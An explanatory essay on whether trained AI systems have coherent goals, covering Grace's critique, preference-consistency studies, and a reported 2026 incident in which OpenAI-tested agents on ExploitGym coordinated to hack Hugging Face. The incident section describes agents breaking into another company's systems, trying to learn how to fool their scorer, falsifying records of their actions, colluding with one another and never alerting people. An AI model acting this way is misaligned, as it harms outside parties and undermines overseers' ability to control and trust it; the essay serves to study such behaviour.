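The revision weakens the argument in some ways. The classic examples involve a programmer who forgets something, as Mickey forgets to penalise flooding. To argue that human values are fragile, Yudkowsky imagined a utility function that omits boredom, so that the best future repeats one pleasant moment forever. Grace replies that this is like a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Networks that learn from many photographs rarely produce faces without noses, so they may not leave out a whole value either. Her comparison applies better to a network's knowledge than to its goals. Grace lists two sources of error, limited training examples and deceptive networks, and more data clearly helps with only the first.

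How far into the future a trained system's goals extend is also less certain. A utility function can give outcomes in a thousand years the same weight as outcomes tomorrow, but training on short tasks might produce goals that end with the task. As Grace points out, a player who only wants to win a timed game of chess has no reason to spend the time accumulating resources.

A system's goal may still differ from the intended one, and if the system pursues that goal competently, access and resources will usually still help it. Developers also lose a safeguard, because there is no line of code where they could find and correct the mistake.

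### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and asked each model many times which of two it preferred, presenting every pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and chose the values that best predicted the answers through the formula

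P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, compared with the quarter expected if models chose at random. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better, and in open-ended questions the largest chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that preferences can become more consistent as models become more capable, although nobody designed the models to have a utility function.

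Other researchers found that such preferences depend heavily on how one asks. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reported that models' answers to political questions changed with the wording and when the models no longer had to pick a listed answer. Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability across question formats in tests of cultural values.

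These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently within each format but differently across formats. The formula would fit well in each format, but neither set of utilities would predict what the model does in a new setting. This looks more like Grace's partial coherence than a single utility function hidden in the weights. As with written dilemmas, the answers have no consequences for the model.

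### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

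OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a specific weakness in a program, and the instructions ruled out other methods. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

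The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 gave access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason. Agents could have several reasons. A broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details appeared in 66, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

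This is the pattern premise 4 describes. The agents wanted to pass, passing seemed to require information, and getting it seemed to require access to another company's computers. They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI ran no such check and a calculated flag would have passed. The attack therefore makes sense only given the agents' beliefs and goals, even though nobody had written down a utility function or a world-model for them.

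Some agents wrote out comparisons like the warehouse robot's. One considered a risky trick that could have shown how the scorer worked. It was more than 90% confident that the flag it had calculated was correct. It thought the trick would help only if the flag was wrong, which it considered less than 5% likely, and it put the risk of spoiling its own task at perhaps more than 20%, so it abandoned the trick. The percentages don't quite add up because the agent was estimating rather than calculating exactly.

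The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the attack as a confirmation of the classic warnings. In thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, he calls it "exactly what has been predicted". That is fair as far as the search for access and the disregard of instructions are concerned. Other behaviour fits the picture of a single-minded maximiser less well:

- Agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some set up automatic reports that would reach the others only after their own run had ended.
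- An agent that wanted to email a researcher for access to data asked the others for consent. Another vetoed this as social engineering, a way of manipulating people into giving access, and the first agent complied. Yet the group went on hacking.
- Agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but took little interest in hiding their written reasoning, which would have exposed them to any scorer that read it.
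- When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents reported this to the group or waited for the service to recover.

Some of the sacrifices may have come from agents that cared only about their own scores, since an agent had little to lose once it believed the scorer would fail it. That doesn't explain all the help that agents gave. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Either way, the agents were coherent enough to do serious damage, even though they were so inconsistent that a single simple utility function would have predicted much of their behaviour wrongly.

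It is less clear whether the agents had acquired a goal different from the one OpenAI intended. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a reader of Cotra suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress similarly attributed the attack to the impossible tasks, which the agents could have admitted they were unable to do. On this reading, the agents had roughly the right goal but gave too little weight to its limits. The transcripts are evidence against a mere misunderstanding, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Agents considered alerting a person in only three to six cases, and none did so.

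The distinction matters for predicting what such agents would do elsewhere. The danger should largely end with the current test if they only want to pass it, but it should recur if training has taught them to seek access and help one another whatever the task. Cotra takes the second possibility seriously. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to an AI takeover. Her personal forecast is that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She adds that these agents made little effort to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, and the investigation found no sign of a plan that extended beyond the tests.

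Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI for much of the analysis because most transcripts were extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and couldn't rule out that it misled them. They didn't have time to check the figures on motives in detail, and the written reasoning behind those figures may not fully explain why the agents acted.

The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators couldn't test it with, for example, a task that could be completed or a scorer it had been told was harmless. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.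 Such experiments could help show whether the behaviour came from a lasting goal or was a reaction to an impossible task.
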